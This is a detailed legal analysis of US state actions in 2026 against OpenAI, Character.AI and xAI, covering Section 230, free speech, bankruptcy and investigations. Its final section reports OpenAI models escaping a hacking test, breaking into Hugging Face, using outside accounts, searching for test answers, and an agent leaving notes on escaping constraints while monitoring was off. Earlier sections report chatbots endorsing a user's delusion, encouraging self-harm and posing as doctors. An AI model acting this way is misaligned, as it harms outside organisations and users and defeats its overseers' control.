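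OpenAI could also raise a free speech defence. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that one victim's widow has told the federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct. Users have a constitutional right to receive information, even when no human wrote it, so OpenAI can argue that liability for true answers would lead it to withhold them from everyone. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. False advertising gets much less constitutional protection than ordinary speech, so the deception claim is the least vulnerable of Florida's ten claims to a free speech defence.

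OpenAI can also point to the warnings in ChatGPT that it makes mistakes, although Florida complains that the company's advertisements do not mention this. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because of such warnings. They probably would not defeat a claim about encouraging self-harm, since few people would read a general notice about mistakes as a warning of that.

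### Section 230 and who supplies the content

Section 230, a federal provision, shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. If someone posts a defamatory comment on Facebook, for example, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Facebook. Florida's courts apply the provision to state-law claims. In *Doe v. America Online* (2001), the state's Supreme Court used it to bar a negligence claim over a user's criminal activity in AOL's chat rooms.

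To use this defence, OpenAI would first have to show that it provides an "interactive computer service". It almost certainly does, because the definition covers nearly any online service with many users.

OpenAI would then have to show that the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of the content. A claim that ChatGPT should not have given a certain answer probably treats OpenAI that way, but claims about its advertisements, collection of children's data or lack of age checks probably do not. Section 230 would therefore not block a large part of Florida's case, whatever the court decided about chatbots.

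Finally, the content must come from someone else. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content as a provider of it, so OpenAI would lose its protection if it was even partly responsible for the text.

OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only rearranges what other people supply. The model learned its language and facts from text that others wrote, and it responds only when a user prompts it. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other websites. They have also protected "neutral tools" that people use for unlawful purposes. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity only if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful.

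Florida could answer that nobody else wrote the sentences in question. A search engine shows an extract that already exists on another site, while ChatGPT composes a new reply, and OpenAI's training affects what it says. If a user writes that his mother is spying on him and ChatGPT tells him he is right, Florida's objection is to the endorsement, which ChatGPT wrote, and not to the user's accusation.

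Florida has the better argument on Section 230 when ChatGPT composes the text, but OpenAI's position is stronger when ChatGPT quotes a web page or corrects the spelling in a user's message. Many answers mix the two, and a court might have to separate them almost sentence by sentence. Altman did not help OpenAI's case when he told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI, although his opinion does not bind a judge.

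OpenAI could also raise Section 230 as a defence if Florida's criminal investigation leads to charges, because the statute has an exception for federal criminal law but none for state criminal law.

No ruling on Section 230 has been reported in Florida's case as of early December 2026, and the state's complaint does not mention the statute. *Garcia* did not settle the matter either, because Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

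### The fight over the court and the September motion

Over the summer, Florida and OpenAI disputed which court should hear the lawsuit. OpenAI moved it to federal court, arguing that the claim about children's data raises a question of federal law. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reported that Florida asked her on 10 July to return it to state court. The state argued that it was suing only under Florida law and had cited the federal law COPPA only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair.

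A state attorney general can enforce COPPA directly, but only in federal court and normally after notifying the Federal Trade Commission. Florida instead used the statute as a standard within a state claim so that it could keep its case in Highlands County, before a local jury. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reported on 10 September that the federal court had accepted this approach and held that it had no jurisdiction over the state's claims. The court also rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which federal law takes over an area so fully that a state claim becomes a federal one. The decision did not address whether OpenAI had broken any law.

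On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for much more than he had in June, filing a motion for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The injunction would stop OpenAI and Altman from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's models bypassed safety restraints, including the Hugging Face intrusion and unauthorised access to an Australian health department's site (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026).

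OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and it could argue that the pause makes an order unnecessary. The state can point out that OpenAI is free to end a voluntary pause at any time. Uthmeier invited Altman to join his request if Altman meant what he had said about slowing down.

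The request about minors fits the June complaint well, but the request about new models does not, because the complaint is about what ChatGPT tells its users and the security incidents involved AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) notes that the motion is nevertheless part of the original case. A Florida judge deciding on a temporary injunction normally considers whether the state is likely to win on the claims it has brought, and whether waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. *Penelas* may also be an obstacle, because the appeals court in that case warned against using injunctions to regulate an industry.

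*Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation, still listed the lawsuit and the motion as undecided in mid-November. The Florida Attorney General described the criminal investigation as "ongoing" on 1 June, and no charges against OpenAI are publicly known.

### What Florida gains and loses by suing alone

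Florida's main gain from acting alone is speed. It sued 53 days after Uthmeier first announced an investigation, whereas the coalition behind New York's subpoena has made no public accusation in almost six months. Florida also chose its own court and claims, and did not need other states to agree before it named Altman or asked for an injunction. It can keep any money it wins. A coalition would probably have struggled to agree on such an aggressive complaint, particularly alongside a criminal investigation.

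The main disadvantage of Florida's approach is that it sued before it had much inside evidence. A state that investigates first can read a company's documents before deciding which claims to bring. Florida will have to get them through discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides in a lawsuit, and OpenAI can try to have claims dismissed before discovery produces much. The criminal investigation may also hinder the lawsuit, because Altman could refuse to answer questions in the civil case if his answers might incriminate him. OpenAI, as a company, has no such right.

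Suing alone is also expensive. Florida has hired a private law firm, Keller Postman, but it cannot divide the work among dozens of attorney general offices as a coalition can. It also has less to offer in settlement talks, because a deal with Florida would not protect OpenAI from legal action by other states. Florida has still taken part in some joint action, signing the attorneys general's letter to OpenAI in August 2026.

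Other states can benefit from Florida's case without paying for it. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a product, or that Section 230 does not cover what it writes, they can cite the ruling in their own cases. They also share some of the risk, because although a Florida ruling would not bind a court in New York or Colorado, OpenAI would certainly cite a favorable one there, even if it won because the complaint was hurried.

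## State actions against Character.AI and xAI

In January 2026, before Florida's lawsuit, Kentucky sued Character Technologies over its companion chatbot app, Character.AI. The same month, California began investigating xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexualised images that people were making with its chatbot, Grok. By the end of November, Character.AI was in bankruptcy and 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale of its users' conversations. Virginia and Oregon had by then sued the companies behind Grok.

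### Texas investigates and Kentucky sues

Character.AI lets people create AI characters and hold long conversations with them. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021. Some of the characters imitate celebrities or cartoon figures, and others call themselves therapists or doctors.

Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened the first of two investigations in December 2024. His office's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations* names Character.AI and fourteen other companies, including Reddit and Discord. Paxton used two laws that are more specific than a consumer-protection statute. The SCOPE Act bars online services from sharing or selling a minor's personal information without a parent's permission and requires them to give parents tools to manage a child's privacy settings. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act requires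 notice and consent when companies collect minors' data. Under rules like these, a state can establish a violation by showing that a company did not give parents the required tools, without showing that anyone was misled.

Paxton's second investigation, in August 2025, was about deception. He sent civil investigative demands, the Texas equivalent of subpoenas, to Character.AI and Meta over chatbots that pose as mental-health professionals, according to Engadget's *Texas AG to investigate Meta and Character.AI over 'misleading' mental health claims*. The Texas Attorney General said in a press release that children who believed they were getting mental-health care were often getting "recycled, generic responses".

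Kentucky sued before Texas did. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the case on 8 January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first that any state had brought over harm from a chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint (2026) makes five claims:

- unfair and deceptive practices, including misleading statements about safety;
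- unfair collection and use of children's data, under the same consumer-protection statute;
- violations of a new state data-protection act;
- violations of older privacy statutes and the state constitution;
- unjust enrichment, meaning that the company should give up what it earned from minors' data and subscriptions.

Kentucky alleges that the app's characters drew children into sexual role play, trivialised drug use and violence, and encouraged suicide. When he announced the case, Coleman cited the suicides of a 14-year-old boy in Florida and a 13-year-old girl in Colorado, according to LegalReader's *Kentucky Files Lawsuit Against Character.AI* (2026). Neither child lived in Kentucky, so a claim for their deaths would fail, but the state could still claim that the company misled Kentuckians about safety.

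The unfairness claims may be harder to win in Kentucky than in New York because Kentucky's statute defines "unfair" as unconscionable, a stricter standard than New York's three-part test. Kentucky therefore alleges that the company deliberately targeted minors and exploited their psychological vulnerabilities.

In its data-protection claim, Kentucky asks for a declaration that the company's conduct "will violate" the act, although the act had taken effect a week before the state sued. The state's lawyers may have drafted that part earlier. They may also have been wary of a provision that gives companies 30 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

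Kentucky had obtained internal documents from the company before it sued, unlike Florida in its case against OpenAI. The state explained in a motion filed with the complaint that it had drawn facts, quotations and screenshots from those documents but had agreed to keep them confidential. It therefore redacted the public version of the complaint, so outsiders cannot assess what may be the most important evidence.

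Coleman also sued Shazeer and De Freitas personally. Kentucky argues that they understood the risks because they had worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release, citing safety concerns. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said that large companies had concerns about "launching products that can say anything" and that a start-up could move faster. The interview is useful evidence of what he knew, but the state's chronology is inconsistent. Kentucky alleges that the founders left Google after a June 2022 controversy over whether LaMDA was sentient, but also says they founded their company in 2021. The state could more carefully argue that they knew about the controversy when they launched the app in September 2022.

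### What Character.AI changed for minors

Character.AI had changed its product before Kentucky sued. On 29 October 2025, it announced that it would stop offering open-ended chats to users under 18 from late November. The company called its measures "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Minors could still use other features, such as Stories, in which they choose a scenario for the characters to act out.

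Kentucky considers the change inadequate, alleging that Stories still depicts violence and explicit relationships and that children can return to open-ended chats by entering a false birth date. Even so, Character.AI removed its main feature for an entire age group, which OpenAI has not done with ChatGPT.

### Pennsylvania's licensing case

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on 1 May 2026 under a much narrower theory. The state accuses the company of "the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery" because some of its characters claim to be licensed doctors, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*. NHPR's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026) reports that the case relies on the state's medical licensing rules.

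Licensing law is useful against chatbots that play doctors because a state can usually stop an unlicensed person from practising medicine without proving that a patient was harmed. But legislators wrote these laws for people, so a court would have to decide whether a company practises medicine when its software plays a doctor. Character Technologies can argue that its users know the characters are fictional, though that defence is weaker if a character insists that it holds a real licence.

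### The First Amendment defence in *Garcia*

Character Technologies had already raised its main constitutional defence in *Garcia*, the private lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, the Florida boy whom Coleman later cited, had formed a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the app's characters. The company asked the federal judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write.

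Character Technologies relied on its users' right to receive speech, an argument OpenAI could also make in Florida. Courts have refused to hold musicians and game publishers liable for suicides that families blamed on their work, including a song by Ozzy Osbourne and the game Dungeons & Dragons. The company argued that a conversation with a fictional character deserves the same protection.

In May 2025, Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage because the company had compared its product with books, films and games without explaining why words that a language model strings together are also expression. Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett questioned whether a platform's decisions to remove posts are protected expression when an AI system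 makes them, because they are then less closely tied to a human's choice of message.

Conway's ruling let most of the case continue but did not establish that chatbot output lacks protection, and no appeals court will review it. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, and *Garcia* was among them.

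If a Kentucky judge treated the output as speech, the state would have to justify any penalty or order that depended on what the chatbots said. The company's best precedent would be *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court gave an interactive medium full protection and was not persuaded by studies linking the games to aggression. States have more freedom to restrict sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check users' ages.

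Kentucky could therefore defend an order to keep minors away from sexual role play more easily than an order to prevent conversations about violence. Free speech is a weaker defence against Kentucky's claims over false safety statements, as in Florida's case. It is also a weaker defence against Kentucky's data claims, which concern what the company did with users' words.

### Bankruptcy and the sale of users' conversations

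Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect users in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says that several states began investigating the company after the 2024 lawsuit over Setzer's death and identified potential consumer-protection and privacy violations.

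The states had not yet turned those findings into binding obligations. They warned the court that the limits on minors' access were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. A settlement might have made the limits binding before the company ran out of money. Companies can run out of money during long multistate investigations, though this is much less likely for one as large as OpenAI.

Bankruptcy does not end the state lawsuits. A filing normally halts litigation against the company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing laws such as consumer-protection statutes, so Kentucky and Pennsylvania can continue to seek court orders. Any financial penalties, however, would compete with other creditors' claims. Kentucky wants $2,000 for each wilful violation, so 16,000 violations would total $32 million, roughly what the app's buyer has offered for the whole platform.

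The sale became the states' most urgent concern. A bankruptcy court can approve a sale of assets free of most earlier claims, and these assets included private conversations. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million for the platform. It had been incorporated in Delaware one day before Character Technologies selected it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge let the bid open the auction on condition that Character Technologies reveal who was behind it, and that Character Technologies identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

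The 42 attorneys general who objected to the sale included those of New York, California, Colorado and Kentucky, but not Texas. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the sale included more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them belonging to registered minors. The buyer would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The states had also objected to a separate deal to license some of the company's technology to Disney.

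Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney won its licence and some of the company's legal claims for $20 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the app running and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This exclusion addresses one of the states' main objections, though the company did not credit them for it.

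Nearly 19 million other accounts remain in the sale, and if Kentucky is right about false birth dates, some of them belong to children. The court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for 7 and 8 December. If it approves them, the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

### California's demand and the 35-state letter to xAI

xAI's problems began when it gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images in December 2025. People took ordinary photographs, mostly of women, and told Grok to undress the subjects. Many of the results appeared on X, Musk's social network, where anyone could see them. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites an analysis that found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one 24-hour period, or roughly 160,000 in a day. Not all of those were necessarily illegal, since the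 count covers suggestive images in general.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January 2026 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Such a letter is a lawyer's demand and does not have the force of a court order. Bonta told xAI to preserve relevant documents and to confirm by 20 January that it had stopped creating and distributing the images, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General issued cease and desist demand to xAI*.

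The letter relied on different laws than the Character.AI cases did. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) states that creating or distributing child sexual abuse material is a crime and that xAI's practices also violated civil law. The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that Bonta cited public-decency laws and a "deepfake" pornography law that had taken effect two weeks earlier. The new law was useful because it covers both the people who make such images and companies that knowingly help them.

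xAI had already begun to restrict Grok. It first stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. Then, late on the day Bonta announced his investigation, it said it had limited image editing for all users, according to Reuters' *California AG sends cease and desist letter to xAI on deepfake images* (2026). Bonta welcomed the recent changes but sent the letter anyway.

On 23 January, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI, as the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) announced. They wanted to know how the company would:

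- make Grok incapable of producing sexual images of children, or of anyone who had not consented;
- remove the images it had already produced;
- act against the users who had made them;
- let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content.

The demands listed in the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* were much more specific than those in the August 2025 letter on chatbots and children. Maryland also cited its criminal laws on sexual images.

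Many criminal image-abuse laws are hard to use against a developer because they target the person who makes or shares an image and require proof of intent. xAI could argue that its users chose to break the law. The attorneys general anticipated this argument. They acknowledged that "bad actors" were involved and that other AI products had similar problems, but wrote that Grok "merits special attention" because of evidence that it had promoted such images and made them easy to produce, according to *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026).

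### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits on 23 November 2026, ten months after the multistate letter. The defendants are SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). Both states sued under their consumer-protection statutes instead of image-abuse laws, which lets them focus on what the companies told the public and how they designed the product.

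Virginia alleges that Musk's companies removed industry-standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users to Grok. Its best evidence may be the system prompt that xAI had published, which contains the company's standing instructions to the model. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia quotes instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. Someone at the company presumably wrote or approved those instructions, so xAI cannot easily blame them on its model's unpredictability.

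The states also used xAI's response to the January scandal against it. Virginia alleges that the company's statements about its new restrictions were false or misleading because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. It adds that limiting the tool to paying users "simply made that generation profitable". Announcing a fix makes a new claim to consumers, and a company can be liable under these statutes if the fix does not work as described. OpenAI could also be liable for its descriptions of age prediction and alerts to parents if they prove inaccurate.

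*Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features, failing to disclose known risks and engaging in "unconscionable" practices. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) calls the lack of safeguards a deliberate choice. Both lawsuits, like Florida's complaint against OpenAI, draw heavily on news reports, so the states will need internal records to prove what executives knew.

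SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that the people responsible had broken its terms of service and worked hard to get around its safeguards. It said it had promptly tightened its protections and kept adjusting them. The strength of this defence depends on whether most of the images required elaborate tricks or only "the click of a button", as the attorneys general wrote in January.

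xAI probably has a weaker First Amendment defense than Character.AI. Sexual images of real children have no constitutional protection, and the highest courts of Illinois and Vermont have upheld laws against sharing intimate pictures of adults without their consent. Wholly fictional images are harder to regulate. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on "virtual" child pornography made without any real child, although states can still prosecute such images if they are legally obscene.

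Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order to stop the violations, and any profits the companies made from them. Oregon makes similar requests. The cases are less than two weeks old, and California is not part of either.

At least 13 states have sued a chatbot developer in 2026: Kentucky, Pennsylvania, Florida, the eight that sued OpenAI in October, Virginia and Oregon. Joanna Forster, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicted a "crescendo effect" in February, when Kentucky's case was the only one. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) also described that case as the possible start of an enforcement wave. New York and Colorado, which appear to be leading the June investigation of OpenAI, are not among the 13.

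### How the type of product affects a state's case

Companion apps sell an emotional relationship. Character.AI told users that its characters were "good at pretending to be real", which helps a state argue that the company expected people to become attached. But the company also warned users in that sentence that the characters are pretending, so a deception claim is stronger against a false statement about safety or a fake medical licence. A state can also ask for a simple remedy, such as an end to open-ended chats for minors. Character.AI ended those chats and continued to operate, so it would struggle to argue that such a restriction is impossible.

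An image generator leaves clearer evidence than a chatbot, because a court can look at a picture and decide whether it is illegal without working out whether months of conversation contributed to a death. Virginia can also point to competitors that built their products to refuse requests for such images, which makes it hard to argue that safeguards are impractical. But consumer-protection law mainly protects customers, and the woman in the picture may never have used Grok. Virginia therefore argues that the companies misled their users about safeguards and exposed them to harmful images. That may be enough to win penalties, but the people in the pictures would probably need image-abuse laws to get compensation.

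General assistants such as ChatGPT are the hardest of the three to challenge as unfair, because a court has to weigh the harm against the benefits. Open-ended chat may reinforce one user's delusion, but it also helps millions of others with homework, code and letters, and OpenAI cannot remove it without removing the product. A state would have to ask for better age checks, different training or more reliable crisis responses, and then show that these would have prevented harm at a reasonable cost. Deception is a more promising claim, because a state can challenge OpenAI's published promises without showing that ChatGPT does more harm than good.

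## The states' response to the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion on 3 August, and Alabama, California and Delaware have since issued subpoenas. Alabama is relying on its consumer-protection statute, although no customer was using the models when they broke in.

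### What happened in July

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data, and had reported the incident to law enforcement.

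On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the models were its own. According to OpenAI (2026), it had reduced their safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, and they had searched for the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. They had also used four accounts on four other online services.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), containing admissions that could help the states. The company disclosed that an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but that the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI also had monitoring software that it did not run on this test. The version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models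 breached Hugging Face. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and said it had not affected OpenAI customers' data.

### The letter from fifteen attorneys general

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led the August letter to Sam Altman. The other signatories came from Florida, Alabama, South Carolina, Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas, Missouri, Kansas, Nebraska, Indiana, Pennsylvania, Idaho, Montana and Utah (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

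They took their facts from news reports and the two companies' posts. They wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was secure, and that it learned of the intrusion only after Hugging Face had detected it and told the FBI. They also listed warning signs from before July. One AI agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, some earlier tests had run with monitoring systems disconnected, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data the tests produced.

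OpenAI's August account supports some of this. The sightings in late May make it harder for the company to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. But OpenAI says it had tested the environment beforehand and that the models got past it using previously unknown flaws, so the states may do better to ask why the company did not watch the test more closely.

The two sides also differ on who discovered the intrusion. In its first post, OpenAI said its own security team had found the activity "internally". Its later timeline dates the internal alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and says the company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. Both versions can be true, because the alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own network, but the attorneys general were right that Hugging Face knew about the break-in first.

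In the short legal part of the letter, the attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including laws on data privacy and consumer protection, but they did not name a statute. They also did not mention computer-crime laws, the obvious ones for a break-in. Those laws generally require knowing or intentional access, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face. Florida's prosecutors face a similar difficulty in their investigation of the university shooting.

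The attorneys general made three demands, none of which was an order. First, they asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including material on the research prototype, earlier intrusions by its models, its internal reviews of the incident, and any complaints about safeguards in testing. A preservation letter does not compel a company to hand over records. But a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit already has a duty to keep relevant evidence, and after this letter OpenAI could hardly claim not to expect one. If it destroyed records, a judge could fine it or tell a jury to assume that the missing records were damaging.

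The fifteen officials also demanded that OpenAI protect employees who engage in "protected whistleblowing activity" or report unlawful or harmful conduct. Employment law already forbids retaliation against protected whistleblowers, so the first part of the demand was little more than a public reminder. Most of OpenAI's staff probably work in California, whose labour laws the officials cannot enforce. The demand may still have encouraged some employees to contact one of their offices.

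Finally, they asked OpenAI to "cease and desist" from tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking, until it could show that it ran them "in a controlled and responsible way". Only a court could have ordered OpenAI to stop, and they did not explain in the letter who would judge whether it had met the standard.

It is also debatable whether stopping the tests would make anyone safer. OpenAI runs them to find out how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs before release. During a long halt, the company could release models without having measured their hacking ability. In December 2025 attorneys general had complained of too little testing before release, though they meant a different kind of testing. The states would presumably answer that a test that breaks into another company is itself dangerous. OpenAI had begun stopping the test runs on 19 July, two weeks before the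 letter, and by late August it was slowly resuming some research under stricter controls. It has not attributed either decision to the states.

### Alabama's subpoena

Steve Marshall, Alabama's attorney general, went further than the other signatories. His office issued a subpoena on 20 August and announced it four days later. In the announcement, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the office called the incident a "massive artificial intelligence data breach". The subpoena itself is narrower. It cites only the investigative section of Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and is addressed to OpenAI's operating company, not Altman.

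The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests and is far easier to assess than New York's June subpoena, which is unpublished. It requires OpenAI to provide all documents about the intrusion and the testing that led to it, the names of everyone involved, and a description of the safety measures in place. It also requires records of any other unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model, with no limit on dates, and documents showing the harm that "any person" suffered. OpenAI had until 10 a.m. on 14 September to respond, with a sworn statement that its answers were complete.

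One request goes well beyond the incident, requiring OpenAI to identify every employee, officer or agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* suggests reading this request together with the August letter's demand to protect whistleblowers. The two are consistent if Alabama wants to interview those employees. But to comply, OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics, some of whom may have spoken in confidence and may not want a state investigator to call them.

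The Next Web also notes that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama's consumers or residents. None asks specifically for advertisements, customer contracts or public statements either, which is odd for an investigation into deceptive trade practices. Marshall's lawyers may think they can collect public statements themselves, and the request for all documents about the intrusion would cover drafts of OpenAI's posts about it. Even so, the subpoena reads more like an investigation of the intrusion itself than a consumer protection case.

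OpenAI could use this to try to narrow the subpoena, but it probably could not block it entirely, because a state has to show little at this stage. Jurisdiction might be a bigger problem for Alabama. The state sent the subpoena by certified mail to San Francisco, and if OpenAI refused to comply, an Alabama court might have to decide whether it has power over a California company in a dispute about tests run elsewhere. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to Alabamians, which supports jurisdiction, but less so if the inquiry has little to do with those sales.

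OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans responded that the company was conducting "a thorough review" with outside advisers and would share a technical report with government authorities and publish its findings. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, two days after Marshall's announcement. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own assessment of the models' behaviour the same day. Publishing a report does not satisfy Alabama's subpoena for the underlying emails and test records. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI met the September deadline.

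### California and Delaware join in

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation by early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. On 1 October he revealed that he had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of its models, Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reported. Delaware has also subpoenaed the company, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

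These two states have a stronger legal position than Alabama because both obtained safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. Bonta could ask whether anyone told the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee about the sightings in May, and whether the committee approved running the tests without monitoring. If the answers showed a breach of California's agreement with OpenAI, he would not need to find a consumer it had misled.

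California also has a law written for companies like OpenAI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. In force since January 2026, it requires the largest developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its duty to report incidents fits the July intrusion poorly, because it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is physically injured. Only California's attorney general can enforce the act, so other states must rely on more general laws.

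### The August group and the June coalition

All fifteen signatories of the August letter are Republicans, according to *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026). Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* calls them "red-state" attorneys general, which is less accurate because one of them represents Pennsylvania, a swing state. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, are Democrats, so officials of both parties are now investigating the intrusion, though not together.

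None of the August letter's fifteen signatories is publicly known to belong to the coalition behind New York's June subpoena. New York and Colorado, which appear to lead that coalition, both have Democratic attorneys general, and neither signed the letter. The two groups may still overlap. All but Kansas and Texas among the fifteen had signed at least one of the two industry-wide letters of 2025, so most had already worked with Democrats on chatbots. The June coalition was investigating ChatGPT's treatment of its users, and a state could easily join that inquiry and also sign a letter about hacking.

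Membership of the August group is a better guide to which states sued. Eight of its fifteen signatories have taken formal action against OpenAI. Florida sued in June, Alabama issued a subpoena, and Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska were among the eight states that sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October plaintiffs filed separately but used the same counsel, and that their complaints share long identical passages.

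### Whether consumer-protection law covers internal testing

Consumer-protection statutes govern trade, but OpenAI was not selling anything when its models attacked Hugging Face. The model that did most of the damage was an unreleased research prototype, and the main victim was another company. Some officials have obscured this by talking about the test as if it were a product launch. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, warned of the consequences when AI systems are "released without sufficient safeguards", according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack*.

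Alabama's act defines trade to include any commerce "affecting the people of this state". That broad definition helps the state's case, but the state must still identify a deceptive or unconscionable practice in the course of that commerce, and a badly supervised experiment is not obviously either.

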